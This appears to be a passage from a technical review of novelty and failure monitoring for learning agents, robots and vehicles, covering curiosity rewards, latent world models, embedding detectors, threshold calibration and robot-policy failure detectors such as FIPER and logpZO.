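*r* = E[log MSE(θ)] − log MSE(θ*)

where the average runs over the beliefs held before the data arrived, and θ* is the updated model, usually the one that fits the data best. The theorem states that

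*r* ≥ IG/*c*

and that *r* is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, provided that different errors imply different probabilities.

The proof starts by rewriting the errors as log-probabilities, which gives *r* = (1/*c*)(log *p*(*D* | θ*) − E[log *p*(*D* | θ)]). The best-fitting model gives the data at least as high a log-probability as the updated beliefs do on average. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so log *p*(*D*) is at least E[log *p*(*D* | θ)]. Together, these two inequalities show that *r* is at least the information gain divided by *c*.

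Hou and colleagues conclude that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that a larger reward always goes with a larger gain. A lower bound does not imply that. Suppose there are only two possible models, the agent believes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and *c* is 1. Two sets of data could give these results:

| What the data show | Reward | Information gain (nats) |
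|---|---|---|
| The first model's MSE is a millionth of the second's | 1.38 | 0.11 |
| The second model's MSE is a quarter of the first's | 1.25 | 0.16 |

The first dataset only confirms what the agent already thought, so it changes the agent's beliefs less, yet it earns the larger reward. Both rows satisfy the theorem. The inequality guarantees that any information gain brings some reward, but this guarantee weakens with more data. In the Gaussian case that the paper works out, *c* is half the number of data points, so a thousand points guarantee a reward of only one five-hundredth of the gain.

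The idealised reward also differs from the algorithm's because the theorem averages over many possible models, weighted by how plausible they were, while the algorithm averages over the recent errors of a single dynamics model. In the maze experiment, the networks updated every 64 steps and the error memory held 100 entries, so the error model learned from a mixture of errors from at least two earlier versions of the dynamics model.

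A second theorem, meant to show that the error model is necessary, states that the simpler design can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. The proof uses an old model that fits the new data better than the updated one. No such model exists if the updated model is the best-fitting one, and Hou and colleagues say they choose it that way in practice, at least approximately. The support for the method therefore comes mostly from its experiments.

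### Tests on digits, mazes and games

On noisy MNIST, Learning Progress Monitoring gave both kinds of pair similar rewards from the start, and the rewards fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent, which subtracts a predicted noise variance, took about 400 steps to reach zero and gave the random pairs higher rewards until then. A third method, which rewards images for being unlike earlier ones, gave the random pairs higher rewards throughout. Each result covers five runs. The speeds are hard to compare because they depend on the learning rate. Hou and colleagues list a rate of 0.001 for their method, while Mavor-Parker and colleagues' published settings for theirs include a rate of 0.0001.

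The three-room maze had 2,176 places to visit, and the agents were rewarded only for curiosity. Averaged over ten runs and three conditions, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,347.6 places, 7.6% more than with the next best method. They visited 1,434.0 with the noisy wall and 1,340.0 with action-triggered noise, the most of any method in both cases. Working back from the overall average, they visited about 1,269 without noise, slightly fewer than the 1,276.1 for the method that rewards dissimilar images. A noisy wall has no obvious way to help an agent explore, so the rise from 1,269 to 1,434 suggests that differences of this size can arise between runs.

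The clearest comparison with ensembles comes from the car in a valley, a standard task called MountainCar. Hou and colleagues divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted the share that each agent reached. The noise comes from the extra action that freezes the car. The table gives averages over five runs with their spreads, and the last column gives the relative fall:

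| Method | Without noise | With noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1% | 67.0 ± 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0% | 61.0 ± 5.0% | 33.1% |
| Temporal distance to earlier states | 82.2 ± 13.6% | 53.5 ± 10.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5% | 28.0 ± 10.1% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric Mapping Agent | 33.0 ± 12.3% | 13.2 ± 4.6% | 60.0% |
| Learned metric between states | 89.2 ± 3.4% | 32.5 ± 11.3% | 63.6% |
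| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1% | 12.8 ± 3.2% | 85.9% |

Adding noise reduced coverage of the valley by far the least for Learning Progress Monitoring, partly because its coverage started lower. Without noise, the ensemble covered about 15 percentage points more of the valley. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring led by six points, but its runs varied by more than that. If the spreads are standard deviations, the six-point lead is smaller than its standard error of about seven points, while the ensemble's lead without noise is more than three times its standard error. The results support the claim that both methods withstand noise better than prediction error does, but they are too uncertain to show which of the two is better in noise.

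On Atari games, the agents also received the game's own rewards. Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. When idle actions brought up random photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The method that did best in *Space Invaders* without the photographs scored zero with them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Learning Progress Monitoring reached meaningful rewards within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million. In a small maze with deadly lava, Learning Progress Monitoring did about as well as a plain prediction-error method, and both beat the rest.

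Hou and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and some of the baselines look weak. RND and the Aleatoric Mapping Agent explored less than half of the valley even without noise, so they might have done better with other settings. Independent tests that tuned every method equally would be more convincing, especially for the ensemble, which was the closest competitor in the noisy valley.

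### Frozen monitors and monitors that learn

Ensemble disagreement is easy to use in a deployed monitor. Engineers train the ensemble on the reference data, freeze it, and set a threshold from its disagreement on held-out ordinary inputs. The monitor then works without further updates or observed outcomes. However, the frozen ensemble's AUROC on the wines was low, so its members may often make the same mistakes in practice.

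Learning progress has no such frozen version. If *f* and *g* stop changing, the reward of Learning Progress Monitoring becomes

*r* = −log (squared error/expected squared error)

where the expected error is e raised to the power *g*. This is the noise-corrected error that detectors obtain by dividing by a variance head, with its sign reversed. It can be a useful score, but it measures how unusual an error is. To find out whether the error can be reduced, the monitor has to train on the suspect input.

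One way to do that safely would be to update a temporary copy of the model, see whether its error falls, and then discard it. The test needs a second outcome. Suppose the update moves the prediction halfway towards the observed value. Applied to the ordinary noisy reading and the novel quiet one from the earlier examples, it changes the expected squared errors as follows:

| Reading | Before the update | After, same outcome | After, a fresh outcome |
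|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but noisy | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Novel but quiet | 0.26 | 0.065 | 0.075 |

Both errors fall to a quarter on the outcome used for the update, because the copy has partly memorised it. The error on the novel reading also falls on a fresh outcome from the same situation, but the error on the noisy one rises, because the copy has moved its prediction towards a random value. A car's monitor could train on the first second of a strange scene and test on the next, if the scene lasted long enough. The delay and extra computation might be acceptable for reviewing logs overnight, but less so for deciding when to brake.

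A similar method could work for text. After training on the first half of a document in an unfamiliar notation, a language model should predict the second half better, whereas training on half of a random access key does not help it predict the other half. Measuring this improvement would stop alarms about familiar keys. It would also miss a password pasted into the children's reading tutor, because the password, though new to the tutor, offers almost nothing to learn. It would likewise miss static from a camera that has just broken, once the model has adjusted to the static's average brightness. A monitor based only on learning progress would miss random novelties and those too complicated for it to learn quickly.

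Keeping the updates is riskier than discarding them. An agent should stop exploring what it has learned to predict, but a fault can still do harm after a monitor has learned to predict it. Suppose a sensor's reading drifts by 0.1 a day, and each night the monitor moves its expected value halfway towards the latest reading. The gap between the two settles at 0.2, so a monitor with an alarm threshold of 1 never detects the drift. After 30 days the reading has moved by 3, and a frozen monitor with the same threshold would have detected the change in the second week. Someone could exploit this to get unusual inputs past an updating monitor by introducing them gradually.

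Unreviewed updates also let anomalies into the reference data, and even slight contamination made ARES much less accurate. But a monitor that never updates will keep flagging the shopping centre's new screen. An operator can limit both problems by updating only on inputs that staff have checked and by running the original frozen monitor alongside the updated one. A growing gap between their scores would reveal a slow drift, though someone would still have to decide whether the drift was a fault or a change in the world.

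## Predicting features instead of raw inputs

Another way to deal with noise is to remove it before computing the error. A model can forecast *features* of the next camera frame, a shorter list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the frame, instead of forecasting every pixel. If the encoder leaves out a flickering screen, the flicker cannot raise the error. Training an encoder to leave out only the noise is difficult.

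### Features that reveal the action

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, whose positions an agent cannot predict and does not need to. The paper sorts the causes of change in an agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it neither controls nor is affected by (such as the leaves). Good features should cover the first two groups and ignore the third.

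Their method trains three networks together. The encoder *φ* turns an observation *s*ₜ into 288 features. An *inverse model* receives the features of two successive observations and infers which action the agent took between them. A forward model receives the first observation's features and the action, and predicts the second observation's features. The agent's curiosity reward is the forward model's error, with *η* setting its scale:

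*r* = (*η*/2) ‖*φ̂*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *φ*(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖²

Without the inverse model, the encoder could reduce this error to zero by giving every observation the same features, which would be useless. The inverse model prevents this because it cannot infer an action from identical features.

The researchers tested the method in a nine-room maze based on the game *Doom*, where the agent received a reward only for finding a vest at least 270 steps away. They then replaced the same 40% of every image with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels had also learned the task without noise, but it did much worse when the noise was added. This noise was easy to ignore because it stayed in one part of the image and was unrelated to the agent's actions.

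### A television with a remote control

A television that changes channels by itself doesn't help the inverse model infer the agent's action, so the encoder can omit it. But if the agent has a button that switches to one of ten channels at random, a change of picture becomes the best evidence that the agent pressed the button. An encoder that processes one frame at a time cannot record the change itself, so it has to record enough about each picture for the inverse model to compare them.

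The encoder might store the channel as ten numbers, with a 1 for the current channel and a 0 for the others. The forward model's best prediction is then 1/10 for each number, so its expected squared error after a button press can't fall below 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, however long it trains. An encoder that sees several frames at once could record only that the picture has just changed, which the forward model can predict from the action, but the inverse model's task doesn't force the encoder to leave out the channel. In Burda and colleagues' maze, the switchable television greatly slowed the agents that used inverse-dynamics features.

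These features may also leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues want them to cover other drivers' cars, yet they write that training gives the encoder no incentive to represent anything the agent's actions do not influence. Burda and colleagues list this as a potential downside but did not measure it. In a car's monitor, the encoder might omit a slanted pickup on the road ahead because the pickup reveals little about whether the car has just steered left or right.

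Burda and colleagues wanted features to be compact, to contain all the important information, and to stay stable during training. None of the four kinds they compared clearly met all three conditions. Raw pixels keep everything but are not compact, and variational autoencoder features are compact but may retain noise. A frozen monitor's features are stable because its encoder no longer changes, so its designers mainly have to decide what information to keep.

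### Prediction in a learned latent space

BYOL-Explore (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) trains its features without an inverse model. It uses a summary of past observations and actions, together with the actions that follow, to predict the features of the next several observations. A second encoder supplies the target features, and its weights move 1% of the way towards the first encoder's weights after every training step. The agent's reward is the squared distance between the predicted and target features, after scaling both to length 1.

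The second encoder starts with random weights, so the initial targets are random features, much like those in RND. The first encoder learns whatever helps to predict them, and the second gradually takes on what the first has learned. When Guo and colleagues kept the targets random throughout, the agent did much worse on Atari games. With learned targets and longer training sequences, it beat the human reference score on all ten games they selected as hardest to explore.

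The encoder's task would be easier if it dropped unpredictable details, but the training loss does not distinguish noise from novelty. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks with "fairly deterministic dynamics" and leave highly random games for later work.

### Explaining an outcome in hindsight

In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues tried to make BYOL-Explore resistant to noise. They compare the problem to betting on a hidden die. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but anyone who knows the rules can explain it afterwards, because the die must have shown a number from 1 to 5. The method therefore tests how well a model can reconstruct an outcome when given a variable *z* that represents the random part.

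A *generator* network produces *z* from the state *x*, the action *a* and the actual outcome *x*′. A *reconstructor* *f* then tries to rebuild the outcome from *x*, *a* and *z*. Reconstruction error alone would be a useless score, because *z* could simply copy the outcome and make the error zero for everything, including novelties. A second term therefore penalises *z* for containing information about the state and action:

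score = (1/*λ*) E‖*x*′ − *f*(*x*, *a*, *z*)‖² + E log [*p*(*z* | *x*, *a*)/*p*(*z*)]

The weight *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose half of all bets are on a six and half are on an even number. If *z* is the number rolled, both terms are zero, because *z* has the same distribution for both bets and, together with the bet, determines the result. If *z* is instead a copy of the result, it is a win for 1/6 of the bets on a six and 1/2 of the bets on an even number. It then carries about 0.09 bits of information about the bet on average, so the second term is positive.

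The second term is hard to compute directly, so the researchers estimate it with a *critic*. This network is trained to identify which *z* belongs to a given state and action, with the other values in a batch of 32 as decoys. They prove that, for a small enough *λ*, the ideal score is at least as large as the divergence between the true outcomes and the model's predictions. If the networks can represent the true dynamics, the score falls to zero after ideal training. An ordinary log-probability score would instead level off at the entropy of the outcomes.

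Jarrett and colleagues tested the method, called BYOL-Hindsight, in a maze with four movable blocks. The agents saw only a five-by-five window around themselves and received only curiosity rewards. The table describes how far they explored over three runs:

| Noise | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole maze | Whole maze | Whole maze |
| Blocks move at random | Little beyond the first two blocks | Whole maze | Whole maze |
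| Random pixels cover a quarter of frames | Worse than with random blocks | Worse than with random blocks | Whole maze, slightly more slowly |
| Random pixels appear when the agent does nothing | Trapped immediately | Much worse | As good as without noise |

In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress when it received only curiosity rewards, while BYOL-Hindsight discovered most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two performed about equally well. BYOL-Hindsight also did better in most of ten Atari games with sticky actions, but those comparisons used only one run per game.

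The researchers also checked what *z* contained. They added a strip of random grey patches to the bottom of the game's image, with a distribution that depended on the agent's action, and trained networks to rebuild the next frame from different inputs:

| Input | Game scene | Random strip |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | Good | Failed |
| State, action and *z* | Good | Good |
| *z* alone | Poor | Poor |
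| Action and *z* | Poor | Good |

The variable had therefore captured the randomness without copying the frame. In *Montezuma's Revenge* itself, Jarrett and colleagues found that some predictable information leaked into *z*, although the penalty removed much of it.

A frozen monitor using this method might also miss anomalies. The generator sees the outcome before producing *z*, so it could encode an anomaly in *z* and let the reconstructor rebuild it with little error. Training discourages this only on the reference data. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* reports a related effect in an anomaly detector for robots, whose world model uses a latent variable to represent hidden properties of the robot's dynamics. Detection was significantly worse when that variable could reflect anomalous behaviour than when the researchers fixed it at its median for ordinary operation.

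### Newer latent world models

Recent experiments show that a detector that predicts latent features can still react to appearance or noise. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tests three world models, LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, on 256 episodes for each task or model. When the researchers gave each model a wrong action but kept the observed outcome the same, prediction error rose for all three, so their forecasts depended on the action.

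Changing the image's colours also raised the error, even though the simulated physics stayed the same. The researchers matched colour changes and wrong actions by how much they altered the pixels. At the two larger sizes of pixel change, the colour change raised LeWorldModel's error more than the wrong action did. But the action test used a moving scene, which already had a higher error than the static scene in the colour test. The wrong actions therefore still had higher absolute scores, which a detector with a single threshold would use.

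Noise can also raise prediction errors in latent space. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses a world model like DreamerV3's, which predicts a distribution for the next latent state and revises it when the observation arrives. The surprise score is the divergence between the revised and original distributions. In two domains, the score grew in proportion to the amount of added noise. The researchers use the score to reject readings from failing sensors, so a high score for randomness is useful in their setting. The result does not show how the model would score noise that was common in its training data.

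AWARE's tests suggest that a learned model may still need a separate correction for expected noise. Removing the division by predicted variance made detection only slightly worse when precise motion-capture equipment measured the robot's state. The loss was larger with noisier measurements from a single camera.

### Scoring a deployed model's own embeddings

Many monitors, including some for robots and language models, use the features that the deployed model already computes, usually called its *embeddings*. This takes little extra computation, and an embedding can leave out noise that the model has learned to ignore. But if two inputs have the same embedding, any detector that uses only the embedding must give them the same score, even if one is ordinary and the other is new.

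Suppose a warehouse robot measures its distance from a shelf, the temperature of its motor and the sound around it. After rescaling, all three have mean 0. The distance and temperature have a noise variance of 0.01, and the sound has a variance of 1. The robot's steering network uses only the distance, so its embedding contains nothing else. With independent Gaussian noise and a false positive rate of 1%, three detectors would have these recalls for a deviation of 0.5:

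| What deviates | Sum of squared measurements | Each square divided by its variance | Embedding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| Motor temperature | 1% | 97% | 1% |

The embedding removes the sound that hides the distance error in the first detector. It also removes the motor temperature, so a detector that uses the embedding flags an overheating motor no more often than an ordinary input. Dividing by the variance reveals both the distance error and the overheating motor, provided the detector has the raw measurements and reliable variances.

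A detector can also use only some of the directions within an embedding. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) filtered the embeddings of image classifiers by keeping only the directions in which the training data varied most. This broadly improved detection for convolutional networks, which suggests that the discarded directions contained more nuisance variation than useful signal. For fine-tuned vision transformers, another type of image network, filtering helped when they chose the directions separately for each predicted class.

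However, the best novelty scores for those transformers mainly measured how badly the usual directions reconstructed an embedding, or how much of the embedding lay outside them. These scores rely on the small variations that a filter discards, so variations that are a nuisance for one detector can be the main sign of novelty for another.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detectors would suit a new network without using any anomalous data. They measured how tightly the network's training embeddings clustered by class and how well the clusters aligned with the classifier's weights, then used these measurements to produce a shortlist of detectors. The best detector on the shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the performance of the best available detector than the strongest single fixed choice did. This figure overstates the practical benefit, because an engineer without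 anomalous examples would not know which detector on the shortlist was best.

The earlier test on bacterial DNA comes close to measuring how much relying on embeddings worsens novelty detection. Distances between a classifier's embeddings did little better than chance, while Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio did clearly better. The DNA sequences therefore contained evidence of novelty that the embedding distances missed. The embeddings may have lost that evidence, or the distance score may not have used it.

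Engineers who have examples of anomalies can distinguish these explanations by training one classifier on the raw inputs and another on the embeddings. If only the first recognises held-out anomalies, the embedding has probably lost the information, and they should add a monitor that uses the raw inputs. If both succeed, they can keep the embedding and try a different novelty score.

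## Thresholds and false alarms in robots and vehicles

A monitor on a robot or vehicle computes new scores many times a second, nearly all of them during ordinary operation. How often it interrupts that operation depends on where engineers set the threshold and whether noise pushes some ordinary scores far above the rest.

### Three ways to set a threshold

The simplest threshold is a quantile of the detector's scores on ordinary inputs that were not used to fit it. For a false positive rate of 1%, engineers score 10,000 of these inputs, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the 9,900th, which leaves 100 above it. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but very low rates need a lot of data, because at a rate of one in 10,000 the same sample would leave only one score above the threshold.

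Fitting a distribution to the scores can give a threshold from fewer of them. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this for SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated cars that scores camera images by an autoencoder's error. They assume that the error at each pixel is Gaussian with its own variance, so the average squared error roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two parameters. They fit this curve to errors from normal driving and set the threshold at the value that only, say, one normal image in 1,000 should exceed.

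The extrapolation fails if the errors do not follow the curve. Suppose 95% of ordinary errors are close to 1, and the other 5%, from wet roads, are close to 10. A Gamma distribution with the same mean and variance puts the 1% threshold at about 9.2. The detector would then flag nearly every wet-road image, which is about 5% of all images.

Conformal calibration adjusts the quantile for the limited number of held-out scores. With *n* ordinary scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

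*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The rule assumes that the held-out scores and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. It passes the threshold only if its rank is above *k*, which has a probability of (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1), and this is never more than α. With 99 scores and a target of 1%, the threshold is the largest score. With fewer than 99, *k* is larger than *n*, and no finite threshold is guaranteed to meet the target.

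Exchangeability fails when the deployed system meets conditions that differ from those in the held-out data. The runway detector by Dario and colleagues shows how much this can matter, although its thresholds came from fitted distributions. The detector cuts off 1% at each end of the distributions of four image properties, so it should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training images. It rejected 19% of the ordinary test images, which showed 79 runways absent from the training data. Some of those images also showed approaches outside the intended range, so not every rejection was a mistake.

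A low false-alarm rate per time step can still interrupt nearly every task. If a task takes 300 steps with independent scores, a 1% rate per step causes at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, of successful runs. Robotics researchers therefore often calibrate on whole runs. For example, they can apply the conformal rule to the highest score from each successful run, which limits the probability of any false alarm during a run. Separate runs are also closer to exchangeable than neighbouring camera frames, which look alike.

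### Who gets the false alarms

Suppose 5% of ordinary inputs are noisy and score higher than all the others. If the overall false positive rate is 1%, all the false alarms come from the noisy inputs, and the detector flags 1%/5% = 20% of them. It catches only anomalies that score higher than at least 80% of the noisy inputs.

Conformal calibration allows this because it limits only the average false-alarm rate over all ordinary inputs. If a wet month raises the share of noisy inputs from 5% to 20%, and the same threshold still flags 20% of them, it flags 20% × 20% = 4% of ordinary inputs. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new inputs are not exchangeable with the held-out ones.

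The number of false alarms also depends on the number of inputs. A camera that records 12 frames a second, day and night, produces about a million frames a day. If 100 of them show real failures, and the detector has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, the daily totals are

false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

failures caught: 0.5 × 100 = 50

Staff would check about 200 false alarms for every failure they found. Reducing that to one would require lowering the false-alarm rate to one in 20,000 without losing recall. A better score would let the monitor catch more failures at the same false-alarm rate, or the same 50 at a lower rate. It would not by itself reduce the 10,000 false alarms, because the chosen rate fixes their number.

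### Separate thresholds for each context

Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each context so that noisy inputs don't raise the threshold for quiet ones. In the earlier examples, the noisy 5% of readings have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 0.01. With a single threshold on the squared error, a 1% overall false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 1.64, and the detector practically never catches a quiet reading that is off by 0.5. If quiet readings have their own 1% threshold, the detector again catches 99% of these deviations.

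The total number of false alarms stays the same, at about 10,000 in a million inputs, but only 500 of them now come from noisy inputs. Anomalies in the noisy context remain hard to detect, because its threshold has to be high. Each context also needs its own calibration data, with at least 99 scores for a conformal rate of 1%.

The monitor must also recognise the context correctly. *SENA*, by Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, uses an image classifier's predicted class to choose one of several monitors, each with its own threshold. The monitor for a class stores internal activations from representative training images that the classifier labelled correctly, and raises an alarm if a new image is too far from them on average. To set the threshold, the researchers compare the distances between correctly labelled images with the distances from those images to misclassified ones. Where the two ranges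 overlap, they take the mean plus one standard deviation.

In 16 tests with images of foreign classes, SENA shared the best average rank with another monitor of internal activations, ahead of three that used the classifier's outputs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of separate thresholds for each class. SENA chooses the threshold by the classifier's predicted class, which is a weakness when the prediction is wrong. For example, if the classifier labels an unfamiliar object a truck, SENA applies the threshold for trucks.

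### Time windows and sequential tests

A monitor can reduce the effect of brief noise by averaging its scores over recent time steps. Suppose ordinary scores are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a lasting anomaly raises their average by 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, longer windows catch it much more often:

| Steps averaged | Threshold above the ordinary average | Recall once the window is full |
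|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 9% |
| 4 | 1.16 | 37% |
| 16 | 0.58 | 95% |

The improvement delays detection. With a 16-step window, the expected average passes the threshold only on the tenth step after the anomaly begins. A robot that produces ten scores a second would keep moving for a second before the alarm. Averaging can also hide brief anomalies. A jump of 5 that lasts one step raises the 16-step average by only 0.31, well below the threshold.

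Averaging does not remove lasting noise. If rain raises every score by 1 for an hour, the 16-step detector flags 95% of the windows, while the single-step detector flags 9% of the steps. Averaging helps with flicker that changes from frame to frame, but it can cause more false alarms in a noisy context unless the score or the threshold already accounts for that context.

A sequential test accumulates evidence without a fixed window. The cumulative-sum test, long used in quality control, keeps a running total of how far each score *s* exceeds a reference value *r*:

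*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *r*)

The test raises an alarm when *C* passes a limit. For the same Gaussian scores, with *r* set 0.5 above the ordinary average and a limit of 5, it raises a false alarm about once in 930 ordinary steps. It detects a rise of 1 in about ten steps on average, and a rise of 3 in two or three. But if rain raises the average by 1, the test also raises a false alarm within about ten steps, and keeps raising them until the rain stops.

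### SelfOracle on simulated roads

SelfOracle was an early system that used an autoencoder's error as a driving alarm. It was meant to warn of collisions and of the car leaving the road. Stocco and colleagues added night, rain and snow to the Udacity driving simulator. The driving networks had learned to steer by imitating a human driver, and their training had included none of these conditions.

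Some versions of SelfOracle reconstructed a single image, and others predicted the current image from the preceding ones. An autoregressive filter smoothed out single odd frames by combining recent errors in a weighted sum. In 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the misbehaviours, up to six seconds in advance, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving.

SelfOracle does not separately estimate how noise varies with the scene. Its Gaussian assumption gives each pixel its own variance, but that variance does not change with the weather. In these tests the rain was new to the driving network as well as random, so an alarm was correct. In light rain the error rose moderately and the car stopped following the centre of the road, and in heavy rain at night it drove off the road. The 1% false alarm rate comes from conditions like those in the training data, so it does not show how often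 SelfOracle would raise false alarms in rain if the car had learned to drive well in it.

### Robots that sample their actions

More recent work monitors robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations. The robot's controller, called its *policy*, learns a distribution of possible actions and samples from it, so the same camera image can lead to different movements. The monitor must therefore handle randomness in the policy's actions as well as in the scene.

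Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a monitor called FAIL-Detect that needs data only from successful runs. They tried several scores, including RND on observations and planned actions, two methods meant to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and a measure of how smooth the planned movement is. The threshold at each time step is the average score of successful runs at that step plus a conformal margin, so it can be higher at steps where successful runs ordinarily have high scores.

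The recommended score, logpZO, uses a normalising flow fitted to the robot's state and camera-image features. The flow maps a new observation to a latent vector, and the score is the vector's squared length. Using only the length avoids estimating the density's determinant term, which is difficult in many dimensions. As in the earlier test of latent noise, a perfect flow would need no higher threshold for familiar noise. But the squared length is lowest at the origin, so an input that maps there would look more ordinary than any demonstration, as in the 1,000-dimensional example.

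Since logpZO uses only observations, a policy's random choice between two good grasps cannot raise its score. A bad choice can raise the score only after its consequences become visible, and Xu and colleagues list poor sampling as one cause of failure. Their version of RND scores the observation together with the planned actions, so it could react earlier.

In the tests on real robots, a person pulled at a towel while the robot was folding it, or the robot started with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar blue spatula. In another, it had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only on white and grey ones. The robot could still succeed in all three cases, so a novelty alarm did not always mean it would fail. Xu and colleagues report that their monitor detected failures more accurately and faster than earlier methods.

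Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, deal with the policy's randomness directly. Their monitor, FIPER, combines an RND score on the policy's embedding of the observation with a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next actions. To measure this uncertainty, FIPER takes a batch of short action sequences sampled from the policy at each step, sorts the planned positions of the robot's hand into bins, one dimension at a time, and calculates the entropy.

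Entropy works better than variance here because a policy can have several good options. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left, at −1, or on the right, at 1, and half of its samples are at each value. The variance is 1. If the samples are instead spread evenly from −1 to 1, many of them lead into the obstacle, but the variance is only 1/3. With eight equal bins, the entropy is 1 bit for the two-way split and 3 bits for the even spread, so entropy correctly ranks the even spread as more uncertain.

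FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window and raises an alarm only if both totals pass their thresholds. A flickering screen may raise the RND score without causing an alarm if the policy's actions stay consistent. Hesitation over which block to pick up also doesn't cause an alarm if the scene is familiar. But this design can miss a novel object that the policy handles confidently but wrongly.

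Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, some with altered objects or starting positions. The table shows averages over all five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Detection time is a fraction of the maximum run length.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
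|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Action entropy alone | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| STAC, which compares successive action plans | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| RND on embeddings alone | 0.67 | 0.18 |

RND gave the earliest alarms, but many were false. When the robot pushed T-shaped blocks, some with altered shapes, RND alone raised its correct alarms after only 2% of the run and had a balanced accuracy of 0.55. FIPER, which combines RND with action entropy, reached 0.71, the same as action entropy alone. The combination helped more when the robot pushed a chair, where FIPER reached 0.96 and RND and action entropy each reached 0.80 alone.

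The threshold had a large effect on the false alarms:

| FIPER's threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quantile at each time step | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Conformal, varying over time | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Conformal, constant | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The main results use the first threshold, which interrupted about a third of successful runs. It limits false alarms only at each step, so it has no guarantee for whole runs. The two conformal thresholds also raised more false alarms than their target rates of 1% to 10%. Part of the excess may come from successful runs in altered scenes, where the guarantee does not apply. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to fit RND and to set the thresholds, although their proof requires separate runs. RND errors are usually smaller on the data RND was fitted to, so reusing the runs would make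 its threshold too low.

Another problem is the small number of calibration runs. The real tasks had only ten successful runs each, and with ten scores the conformal rule has no finite threshold for a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%. Most of the tested rates were lower than that.

The researchers also compared ways to combine scores over time. Judging each step alone flagged most successful runs, while a sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms with little extra delay. Adding up all scores since the start could raise accuracy, but alarms came much later. With this method, failed runs were detected largely because they lasted longer and so had higher totals. The comparison somewhat overstates the performance of the chosen windows, because the researchers selected the window lengths and threshold types by their results on the same five tasks.

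### RND and flows on general-purpose robots

Tests by another group gave less encouraging results for RND. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, monitored vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. They compared RND and logpZO with their own method, Hide-and-Seek, on tasks that the detectors had trained on and on new tasks. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy on trained tasks, then on new ones:

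| Model and setting | RND | logpZO | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.526 / 0.509 | 0.658 / 0.545 | 0.852 / 0.834 |
| π₀, simulation | 0.706 / 0.520 | 0.786 / 0.681 | 0.885 / 0.892 |
| π₀.₅, simulation | 0.628 / 0.551 | 0.618 / 0.674 | 0.856 / 0.713 |
| π₀.₅, real robot, cubes | 0.517 / 0.547 | 0.699 / 0.660 | 0.966 / 0.914 |
| π₀.₅, real robot, kitchen | 0.679 / 0.615 | 0.895 / 0.837 | 0.968 / 0.972 |

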